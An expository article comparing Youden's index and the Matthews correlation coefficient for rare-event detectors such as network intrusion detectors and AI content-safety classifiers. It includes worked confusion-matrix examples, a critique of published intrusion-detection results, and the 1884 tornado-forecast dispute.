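# Youden's index and the Matthews correlation coefficient in intrusion detection, and whether they should govern how AI safety classifiers are reported

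## What the measures count, and what happens to them when harmful cases are rare

Youden's index (J) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) each summarise in a single number how well a yes-or-no classifier separates two kinds of case. W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, though C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. Udny Yule described MCC in 1912, before it had its present name, and statisticians know it as the phi coefficient (below, φ instead stands for the share of cases that are harmful). Researchers now recommend both measures for detectors of rare harmful events, where the more familiar measures, accuracy and F1, can mislead.

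An intrusion detection system (IDS) is one such detector. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, define it as a device or program that monitors a computer system or network for unauthorised use, misuse or abuse. Some look for known attack patterns, and others look for departures from normal behaviour. Some only raise an alarm, while others also act to stop the attack.

Similarly, a safety classifier checks what users send to a chatbot, or what the chatbot is about to answer, and flags harmful content. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes the practice as widespread in chat applications. Similar classifiers screen messages between people. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that looks for fraud, bullying and gambling harm on platforms with young users.

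Harmful cases are rare in both network traffic and chat services. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If there is one attack for every hundred harmless events, the detector will produce 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Tuzhykov makes the same point about text safety, where an error rate that looks small on a balanced test set can mean that most of the flags reaching a moderator are wrong.

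### Four counts, and the measures that come from them

Every measure discussed here comes from a table with four cells. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use a test set of 1,000 cases with 100 positives. With "harmful" in place of "positive", their example looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
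| Harmless | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

With N for the total number of cases, the measures are:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (φ), or base rate | Share of all cases that are truly harmful | (TP + FN) / N | 0.10 |
| True positive rate (TPR), also recall, sensitivity or detection rate | Share of harmful cases that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
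| False positive rate (FPR), or one minus specificity | Share of harmless cases that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 |
| Precision, also positive predictive value or Bayesian detection rate | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.47 |
| Flag rate (β) | Share of all cases that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | (TP + FP) / N | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / N | 0.89 |
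| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 |
| Youden's index (J), or informedness | Gap between the two rates | TPR − FPR | 0.70 |
| MCC | Correlation between true and predicted labels | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.56 |

TPR and precision are easy to mix up because both have true positives in the numerator. TPR divides them by the number of harmful cases, so a security team can use it to see how much it is missing. Precision divides them by the number of flags, so an analyst who opens an alarm can use it to judge how likely the alarm is to be real. In the example, the classifier finds four in five harmful cases, but more than half of its flags are wrong.

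F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its inputs, so high recall alone cannot produce a high F1. But the formula leaves out true negatives. Baygin and colleagues hold TP at 90, FN at 10 and FP at 10, and increase the true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.900 throughout, although the classifier wrongly flags every harmless item when there are no true negatives and only about one in a thousand when there are 10,000. MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899 over the same range.

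J runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when the classifier flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, in which case a flag is no evidence that a case is harmful. J equals twice the balanced accuracy (the unweighted average of TPR and specificity) minus one, so the two measures give the same information on different scales.

MCC also runs from −1 to 1. Write 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, then 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, and MCC is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. This gives a direct link to J. The covariance of the columns is the share of cases that are both harmful and flagged, minus the share that random flagging at the same rate would produce: φ × TPR − φ × β. Because β = φ × TPR + (1 − φ) × FPR, that difference simplifies to φ(1 − φ) × J. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves

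MCC = J × √[ φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β) ].

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) derive the same formula from the cell counts in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. In this formula, MCC is J times a factor that compares the split between harmful and harmless cases with the split between flagged and unflagged cases. When the classifier flags as many cases as are harmful, the factor is one and MCC equals J.

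For a classifier that never flags anything, precision and MCC are both zero divided by zero. Baygin and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a widely used software library, reports an MCC of 0 in this case by convention.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers first produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair of TPR and FPR, called the operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Random flagging lies on the diagonal, and J is the height of an operating point above it. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, and it does not depend on which threshold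 is chosen. In Tuzhykov's English tests for gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the rule that turned its output into an action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. All the measures in the table above are calculated at one operating point, so a different threshold on the same scores would change them. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a threshold for one simulated classifier and obtained TPRs from 0.78 to 0.95 and precisions from 0.70 down to 0.35.

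### One filter at five prevalences

Filter A is an invented classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01. In this example, both rates stay fixed and only the share of harmful cases changes.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.945 | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
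| MCC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.089 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.083 | 0.009 |

The column for 0.1% works out as follows for 100,000 cases.

1. Prevalence fixes the totals: 100 cases are harmful and 99,900 are harmless.
2. The two rates fill the cells. Filter A flags 90 of the harmful cases and misses 10. It flags 999 of the harmless ones and lets 98,901 through.
3. Precision is 90 / (90 + 999) = 90 / 1,089 = 0.083.
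4. Accuracy is (90 + 98,901) / 100,000 = 0.990.
5. F1 is 180 / (180 + 999 + 10) = 180 / 1,189 = 0.15.
6. J is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89.
7. For MCC, the flag rate is 1,089 / 100,000 = 0.01089, so MCC = 0.89 × √[(0.001 × 0.999) / (0.01089 × 0.98911)] = 0.89 × 0.305 = 0.27.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, use the same two rates for a hypothetical defence against deepfake fraud. In their example, when 0.1% of interactions are attacks, the defence stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped.

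Accuracy rises from left to right while precision falls sharply. Accuracy is a weighted average of TPR and specificity, and prevalence sets the weights. Filter A is better on harmless cases (0.99) than on harmful ones (0.90), so its accuracy approaches 0.99 as harmful cases become rarer. It rises only because the mix of cases changes. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, which exceeds Filter A's once prevalence drops below about 1.1%. At 0.1% prevalence, that rule scores 0.999. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives this as the reason to distrust accuracy on network traffic, where calling everything benign already scores well.

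Precision falls when harmful cases are rarer because there are fewer of them to catch, while harmless cases still produce false alarms at the same rate. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a case is harmful multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 90 for Filter A. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that a case is harmful are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent re-offending, states that at 1% prevalence TPR must be at least 99 times FPR before half the flags are right. By the same reasoning, the ratio must reach 999 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 9,999 at 0.01%.

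MCC hardly changes as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, then drops quickly. At 10%, Filter A flags 9.9% of all cases, which nearly matches the share that is harmful, so the factor linking MCC to J stays near one. But the flag rate cannot fall much below the FPR of 1%, however rare harmful cases are. Once prevalence is well below 1%, MCC falls roughly in proportion to the square root of prevalence, and precision roughly in proportion to prevalence itself. Between 0.1% and 0.01%, precision falls by a factor of about nine and MCC by a factor of about three.

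The same pattern appears in a classifier weaker than Filter A. For one with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, Baygin and colleagues report that precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%. MCC fell from 0.704 to 0.074, accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, and J stayed at 0.70.

Tuzhykov tested a real product's social-engineering detector, which flagged 92.5% of harmful English messages and 4.3% of harmless ones. Its precision was 95.7% on a test set that was about half harmful. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to roughly 18% if one message in a hundred were harmful. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious 8.3%, calculated from the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range for each rate.

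### Imbalance is one thing, a change of prevalence another

Researchers often justify their choice of measure by saying that the data are "imbalanced". In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found that they rarely explain what they mean or how the measure deals with the imbalance. The word can refer to two separate conditions.

A dataset has class imbalance when one class is much rarer than the other. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measures imbalance by dividing the share of the largest class by the share of the smallest. A prevalence shift is a difference in how common a class is between two datasets, typically the test set and the cases the classifier meets in use. Either can occur without the other. If 1% of cases are harmful in both the test set and real traffic, the test set is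 heavily imbalanced, but its precision still applies to that traffic, provided the error rates hold. When half the test cases are harmful, the set is balanced, but its precision is badly wrong for traffic that is 0.1% harmful. Tuzhykov's test set is nearly balanced, with 1,179 harmful cases and 1,153 harmless ones, so the study recalculates precision for lower prevalences.

Public intrusion datasets vary widely in their share of attacks. *BARS* (2026), a study of false-alarm reduction, uses three of them. Harmless traffic is the majority in CICIDS2017, attacks moderately outnumber harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15, and attacks outnumber harmless records by more than a hundred to one in CICDDoS2019. On data with a mix close to the last, 99 attacks to every harmless record, Filter A's precision would exceed 0.999 and its accuracy would be 0.90, but its MCC would be only 0.28, about the same as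 when one case in a thousand is harmful. The unreliable results would now be the records that Filter A leaves alone, about 91% of which would be attacks. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low MCC alone whether the problem lies in the records a filter flags or in those it leaves alone.

Opitz tests whether a measure depends on prevalence by multiplying all the cases of one true class by some number, keeping the proportions of right and wrong decisions within that class the same, and checking whether the measure changes. In Opitz's example, a classifier gets 15 of 25 cases of class x right and 10 of 15 cases of class y. Doubling class y gives 20 right out of 30. Accuracy rises from 25/40 (0.625) to 35/55 (0.636), but J stays at 0.27 because the proportion of correct decisions in each class hasn't changed.

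Godau and colleagues ran the same kind of test on trained networks, using 30 medical image tasks. They scored each network on a balanced test set and again on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest, a much milder imbalance than in network traffic. Accuracy changed by as much as 0.41, F1 by 0.46 and MCC by 0.32. Each figure comes from the worse of two set-ups for that measure, one with recalibrated scores and one without. Balanced accuracy, and therefore J, gave a reliable estimate throughout.

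These comparisons change only the class mix. In real shifts, as Baygin and colleagues caution, the cases within each class usually change along with their number, so TPR, FPR and J change too. J is independent of prevalence only in that prevalence does not appear in its formula.

### The disagreement over what a reported number should do

Anyone who has TPR, FPR and prevalence can calculate every other measure in the table. The disagreement is about which single figure a report should put first, and whether that figure should change with prevalence, not about the arithmetic.

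Prevalence can change which of two classifiers has the higher MCC. A second invented classifier, Filter B, has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.0001, so it misses four times as many harmful cases as Filter A and raises one hundredth as many false alarms. Filter A scores higher on J at every prevalence, 0.89 to 0.60. It also scores higher on MCC when half the cases are harmful, 0.89 to 0.65, but when one in a thousand is harmful, Filter B scores higher, 0.72 to 0.27.

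Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for J in *Balanced Accuracy*, which studies classifiers that label the outputs of language models. Their first requirement for a measure is that it should not change with the class mix of the labelled test set. That mix often depends on how somebody happened to collect the data. Chicco and colleagues, who argue for MCC, accept much of this. They observe that in many medical studies the prevalence depends on how large a control group the researchers happened to recruit. Where it bears no relation to the population of interest, they think it may be best to ignore measures that depend on prevalence, including MCC.

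The opposing view is that people who act on the flags need measures that depend on prevalence. A team that can investigate a hundred alarms a day needs to know how many will be real, and that number depends on prevalence. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) argues that rates within each class give only a partial picture because they do not change with prevalence. Godau and colleagues give evidence of how unstable the prevalence-dependent measures are, but they also allow that such measures can be much better at reflecting what clinicians want to know.

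## The case for the Matthews correlation coefficient

Supporters of MCC want a single number that reflects both how much harm a classifier finds and how reliable its flags are. J depends only on the error rates within each true class, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman likewise argue in *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) that balanced accuracy cannot reveal poor precision on imbalanced data.

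B. W. Matthews used the coefficient in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structure. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, credit Baldi and colleagues with proposing it in 2000 as a standard for machine learning. They recommend it over accuracy and F1, and in 2021, with Tötsch, they recommended it over J as well. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), Chicco and Jurman call for MCC to be the standard measure for all yes-or-no classification. At the time, they found about 20,000 articles on Google Scholar that mentioned MCC, compared with 612,000 that mentioned the ROC curve.

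### Four rates behind one number

Chicco and colleagues start from four rates: TPR, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are truly harmless. They argue that, of the measures they compare, only MCC lets a reader who sees a single figure be sure that all four rates are high.

| A high value of | guarantees a high |
|---|---|
| MCC | TPR, specificity, precision and NPV |
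| J | TPR, specificity, and at least one of precision and NPV |
| F1 | TPR and precision |
| Accuracy | TPR and precision, or specificity and NPV |

Chicco and colleagues call J "clearly misleading" in their main example against it, where a classifier correctly identifies 90,000 of 100,000 positives and nine of only ten negatives. TPR and specificity are both 0.90, so J is 0.80. Accuracy (0.90) and F1 (0.95) are also high. But only nine of the 10,009 cases the classifier calls negative are actually negative, so NPV is 0.0009, and MCC is 0.027.

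Nearly all cases in this example are positive, whereas positives are usually rare in security. If the labels are swapped, ten of the 100,010 cases are harmful, and the classifier catches nine of them and raises 10,000 false alarms. J and MCC do not change, because neither depends on which class counts as positive, but F1 drops from 0.95 to 0.002. The example therefore counts against J and accuracy whichever class is rare, but against F1 only when harm is the common class.

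The guarantee follows from the identity that links MCC to J. Dividing the covariance of true labels and flags by the variance of the true labels gives J. Dividing it by the variance of the flags instead gives precision + NPV − 1, which is how much more often flagged cases turn out harmful than unflagged ones. Powers introduced this second measure in 2003 under the name markedness. For any classifier better than chance, MCC is the geometric mean of the two:

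MCC = J × √[ φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β) ] = √( J × markedness ).

J cannot exceed either TPR or specificity, and markedness cannot exceed either precision or NPV. Because the square of MCC is the product of J and markedness, and neither can be above one, none of the four rates can be lower than that square. An MCC of 0.9 therefore means that each rate is at least 0.81, while an MCC of 0.7 guarantees only 0.49. Chicco and colleagues recommend aiming for a value close to 1 and give 0.9 as an example of a score that guarantees very high values for all four rates, but a filter with that score could still miss up to 19% of harmful cases.

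An F1 of 0.9 means that TPR and precision are both at least 0.82, so MCC's extra protection is against low specificity and low NPV. When harm is rare, this adds little, because both are usually high anyway. At a prevalence of 0.1%, any filter better than chance has an NPV of at least 0.999, and any filter with a precision of 0.5 or more has a specificity of about 0.999 or higher.

Low and middling MCC values are harder to interpret. Chicco and colleagues describe a medical test that finds 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its J is 0.94, its MCC 0.136 and its precision 0.02. They warn against taking the low MCC to mean that the test is close to guessing. A positive result raises the chance of illness about 19-fold, from 0.1% to about 2%, and a negative result lowers it to about one in 100,000. The test could therefore still help choose who needs further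 examination.

Another of their examples, again with the labels swapped, has 11 harmful cases among 90,011. The classifier catches one of them and raises no false alarms. Its J is 0.09, but its MCC is 0.30. That is slightly above Filter A's MCC of 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.1%, although Filter A catches 90% of harmful cases. A middling MCC can result from many false alarms or many misses, which is awkward for anyone who tunes a threshold to maximise it.

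The argument against AUROC is partly the same. Chicco and Jurman object that a high AUROC guarantees nothing about precision or NPV, and that the area includes a corner of the plot where TPR is below 0.5 and FPR is above it, which makes up 30% of the area in their example. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the area under every curve that passes above the centre of the plot includes that whole corner. The corner therefore adds 0.25 to each area and cannot change which of two such classifiers ranks higher. In their own comparison, they calculate MCC at a score threshold of 0.5, and they concede that it is legitimate to ask "why 0.5?"

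### A test on rare network attacks

Security researchers have begun to argue for MCC. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) recommend using balanced accuracy and MCC together, but warn that balanced accuracy may mislead when the classes are extremely imbalanced. They had seen little use of MCC in cybersecurity.

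Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, tested the coefficient on three rare kinds of attack from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of simulated traffic. Each record is a flow, roughly one network connection. The infiltration subset has 36 attack flows and 20,000 harmless ones. The subset for Heartbleed, an attack that exploits a flaw in encryption software, has 11 attack flows and 50,000 harmless ones. The web-attack subset, which combines password guessing, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, has 2,180 and 20,000. Thiyagarajan and Williams ran 30 classifiers from the WEKA toolkit, from single decision rules to ensembles of many models. They evaluated each with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

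Eleven of the 30 classifiers caught none of the 36 infiltration attacks, but their accuracy was still 99.82% because 20,000 of the 20,036 flows were harmless. Their MCC was 0, the conventional value for a classifier that never flags anything. Chicco and Jurman justify this convention by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and showing that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks. The best classifier, DecisionTable, caught all 36 attacks, with an accuracy of 99.995% and an MCC of 0.986. Thiyagarajan and Williams conclude that accuracy hides failures on rare attacks and that MCC is more trustworthy.

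The study compares MCC only with accuracy, but it also reports the share of attacks caught, which together with accuracy is enough to recover the counts and calculate J and F1.

| Classifier | Attacks caught (of 36) | False alarms (in 20,000) | Accuracy | J | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecisionTable | 36 | 1 | 99.995% | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| OneR | 36 | 5 | 99.975% | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.937 |
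| JRip | 30 | 3 | 99.955% | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| RandomForest | 26 | 0 | 99.950% | 0.722 | 0.839 | 0.850 |
| RandomCommittee | 26 | 2 | 99.940% | 0.722 | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| LogitBoost | 24 | 0 | 99.940% | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| ZeroR (never flags) | 0 | 0 | 99.820% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

J and F1 identify the classifier that never flags anything as clearly as MCC does. MCC does have one advantage over J in these results. DecisionTable and OneR have the same J to three decimal places, although OneR raises five times as many false alarms, while their MCCs differ by 0.05, as do their F1 scores.

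Thiyagarajan and Williams write that DecisionTable had a slightly lower accuracy than weaker models, but in their results its accuracy of 99.995% is the highest of any classifier on infiltration. The classifiers range from useless to nearly perfect, and their accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the useless ones do not rank highest. Among 28 of the 30 classifiers, accuracy and MCC never rank a pair in opposite orders. The figures reported for the other two are internally inconsistent. For example, BayesNet's reported accuracy and detection rate imply an MCC of about 0.77, but the study gives 0.227.

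On Heartbleed, BayesNet has lower accuracy than a classifier that flags nothing. BayesNet caught all 11 attacks and raised 12 false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.976%. Flagging nothing makes 11 errors instead of 12, so it scores 99.978%. BayesNet's MCC is 0.69, and F1 (0.65) and J (above 0.999) also place it far ahead of flagging nothing.

Two other statements in the study are wrong. Its conclusion states that none of the classifiers detected any attacks, but many did, and several detected all of them. For web attacks, the study lists the classifiers that never flag anything at 99.82% accuracy, the same figure as for infiltration. The correct figure is 90.2%, because 20,000 of the 22,180 flows are harmless. With that figure, anyone reading the accuracy column would see the gap between these classifiers and the best models, which reach 99.9%.

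Flaws in the data limit what any measure can show. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the creators of CICIDS2017 labelled flows by network address and time of day alone. A connection from the attacker's machine during an attack therefore counts as an attack even when the attacker sent no data through it. Most of the flows labelled as web password guessing and cross-site scripting are of this kind, so the web-attack MCCs of 0.99 may partly reflect how easily a classifier can recognise an empty connection. OneR's result on infiltration is another reason for caution, because OneR caught every attack using only one feature of each flow. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release, removes duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and has 104 web-attack flows left. It leaves infiltration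 and Heartbleed out of its experiments.

Thiyagarajan and Williams capped the number of harmless flows in their subsets, yet they also state that the imbalance reflects the original traffic and is not a product of sampling. *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* (2018) lists 2,273,097 harmless flows in the full dataset, with the same 36 infiltrations. The full dataset therefore has about 1.6 infiltrations per 100,000 harmless flows, whereas the subset has 180. Even on the afternoon of the infiltration attack, there were only about 12 infiltrations per 100,000 total flows, based on the count of 288,602 flows in *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025).

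The cap has a large effect on MCC. Suppose DecisionTable still catches every infiltration and raises one false alarm per 20,000 harmless flows, but prevalence falls to 2 in 100,000. In every 100,000 flows, it would catch two attacks and raise five false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.97 to 0.29 and MCC from 0.986 to about 0.53, while J and accuracy would hardly change.

### How close MCC comes to F1 when harm is rare

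The near-identical F1 and MCC columns in the infiltration results are no accident. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that if the true negatives grow without limit while the other three counts stay fixed,

MCC → √( precision × TPR ).

The proof divides the top and bottom of the MCC formula by TN. The numerator becomes TP − FP × FN / TN, and its second term approaches zero as TN grows. The two factors in the denominator that contain TN each approach one. The limit is therefore TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)], the geometric mean of precision and TPR. A later version of the paper adds a computer-checked proof.

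Ecologists had noticed the same limit when measuring how often two species occur together. They wanted a score that would not change when a survey added places where neither species lives. Network data raise a similar problem, because the number of harmless flows depends partly on how software divides the traffic. Engelen and colleagues found that a fault in the software behind CICIDS2017 had split the ends of connections into separate flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset. When attacks are rare, extra harmless flows that raise no false alarms barely affect MCC, and they do not affect F1 at all.

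Crall's limit keeps the number of false alarms fixed. In practice, more harmless traffic usually brings more false alarms, which lowers both precision and MCC. The approximation still works if FPR is far below TPR and harmful cases are much rarer among the unflagged cases than among the flagged ones. For Filter A at a prevalence of 0.1%, it gives √(0.90 × 0.083) = 0.273, and the exact MCC is 0.271.

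F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two rates, precision and TPR. The harmonic and geometric means are equal when the rates are equal and differ little when they are close. If one rate is much lower than the other, the geometric mean is higher. At a prevalence of 0.01%, Filter A has an F1 of 0.018 and an MCC of 0.089. The classifier that caught one harmful case in eleven without a false alarm has an F1 of 0.17 and an MCC of 0.30. MCC tends to be higher than F1 when harm is the rare class, although Chicco and Jurman warn that F1 can be inflated on imbalanced data.

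In malware detection, F1 and MCC moved together even at a milder imbalance. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. They took the malware first from Chinese app stores and then from Google Play, the source of the harmless apps. For one detector, switching to Google Play malware lowered F1 from 0.851 to 0.722 and MCC from 0.836 to 0.695, while accuracy fell only from 0.972 to 0.948.

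Some complaints about F1 in intrusion detection concern a variant called weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes in proportion to class size. Harmless traffic therefore dominates the score when attacks are rare. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found a weighted F1 above 0.998 on types of attack that the detector had not seen in training, even where it caught none of them. F1 for the attack class alone would be zero in those cases. They do not rely on MCC alone and also report the detection and false alarm rates.

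### Prevalence and the ranking of classifiers

Filter A (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.01) and Filter B (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.0001) swap ranks on F1 as well as on MCC when harmful cases become rare.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Filter A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| MCC, Filter B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| F1, Filter A | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
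| F1, Filter B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Filter B overtakes Filter A on MCC when prevalence falls to just over 2%, and on F1 when it falls to just under 2%. A developer who compares the filters on a balanced benchmark would choose A using either measure. If one case in 10,000 is harmful in real use, B would lead by a wide margin on both.

A supporter of MCC can reply that the ranking ought to change. In a million cases at the lowest prevalence, Filter A catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Filter B catches 60 and raises about 100. A team that has to read every flag may well prefer B. But B misses 30 more harmful cases, and whether that is worth about 9,900 fewer false alarms depends on the type of harm, which MCC's formula doesn't take into account.

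MCC and J can also rank classifiers differently on a single dataset. Chicco and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. A decision tree had the highest MCC (0.447) but only the second-highest J. Naive Bayes had the highest J (0.444) but the lowest MCC (0.408). Each test set contained only about a dozen people, so differences of this size are weak evidence about which classifier is better. Chicco and colleagues also note that the four rates differed much more between classifiers than MCC did, and that MCC does not capture those differences.

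Arp and colleagues favour precision and recall for rare events, but they add that these can mislead when harmful cases are over-represented in the test data, and that MCC is then more suitable. Yet this is the case in which MCC needs most care. It falls more slowly than precision as harm becomes rarer, but it still falls a lot, as Filter A's figures show.

Chicco and colleagues are more careful on this point than many who cite them. Besides warning about arbitrary test-set prevalence, they write that TPR and specificity describe a classifier completely, while any measure involving prevalence describes its performance on a particular dataset. They advise using J to compare classifiers tested on different datasets. They generally prefer MCC, but only when the two classes matter equally and identifying the true classes correctly matters as much as making reliable predictions. If the positive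 class matters more, they write, F1 can be more relevant. People who build detectors for attacks or harmful content usually do care more about the harmful class, so this advice gives them little reason to prefer MCC to F1.

The dependence on prevalence has a remedy. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that precision and F1 can be recalculated for any prevalence from TPR and FPR. They advise against resampling the test set to imitate real traffic, since this can add large errors to the estimates. We can recalculate MCC in the same way using the identity above, because TPR, FPR and the chosen φ also determine β. Reporting an MCC of 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.1% is therefore meaningful for Filter A, whatever the mix in the test set.

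This calculation needs TPR and FPR, which cannot be recovered from MCC and the test prevalence alone. LogitBoost and RandomCommittee have almost the same MCC on the infiltration subset, 0.816 and 0.819. RandomCommittee caught two more attacks but raised two false alarms, while LogitBoost raised none. If their TPR and FPR stayed the same at a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, LogitBoost's MCC would still be 0.82, but RandomCommittee's would fall to 0.30. This comparison is uncertain because LogitBoost's true false alarm rate may not be zero, even though it raised no false alarms in 20,000 flows. If the true rate were one in 20,000, LogitBoost's MCC at that prevalence would be 0.37.

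## The case for Youden's index

Supporters of J want a score that depends on the classifier and not on the mix of cases used to test it. The index comes from medicine. Diagnostic tests only partly separate sick people from healthy ones, so Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate them and to decide whether two tests really differ.

### An early dispute over tornado forecasts

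The formula first appeared in an argument about rare events. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Service published forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in 18 US districts. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research centre, pools the forecasts into one table of 2,803. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases, of which Finley predicted 28 and missed 23. He also raised 72 false alarms. His forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that somebody who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

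*Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) traces the replies. Within two years, three other Americans had proposed better scores, each corresponding to a measure that researchers still debate.

| Proposed by | Score in present-day terms | Value for Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Finley, 1884 | Accuracy | 0.966 |
| Gilbert, 1884 | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.228 |
| Peirce, 1884 | J | 0.523 |
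| Doolittle, 1885 | MCC squared | 0.142 |

Gilbert's ratio equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks forecasts in the same order as F1. Doolittle's index corresponds to an MCC of 0.377. J is much higher because there were only 72 false alarms in 2,752 cases without a tornado. CAWCR notes that J is close to TPR when events are this rare.

Peirce's derivation, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, treats the forecasts as the work of two imaginary witnesses. An infallible witness answers a share i of the questions. An ignorant witness answers the rest and says "tornado" at a fixed rate j, whatever the weather. The two rates are then

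TPR = i + (1 − i) × j

FPR = (1 − i) × j.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes the guesses and leaves i, so J is the share of questions that the infallible witness answered. We would expect Finley's record if the infallible witness answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant witness said "tornado" in about 5% of his answers.

J and MCC rank some of Finley's forecasts differently. In April, Finley predicted 11 of 14 tornadoes and raised 14 false alarms in 920 quiet cases, for a J of 0.77 and an MCC of 0.58. The scores Beh reports for one set of May forecasts imply that Finley predicted 8 of 14 tornadoes and raised two false alarms in 544 quiet cases. That gives a lower J, 0.57, but a higher MCC, 0.67. Most of the gap in MCC arises because tornadoes occurred in 2.5% of the May cases but only 1.5% of the April ones. At May's prevalence, April's error rates would have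 given an MCC of 0.66.

### Informed decisions and copied answers

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, offers a modern counterpart to Peirce's share of infallible answers. Powers calls J "informedness" and interprets it as the probability that a decision is informed rather than a guess. Powers also compares it to a gambler's edge and to the score on a multiple-choice exam marked so that guessers average zero.

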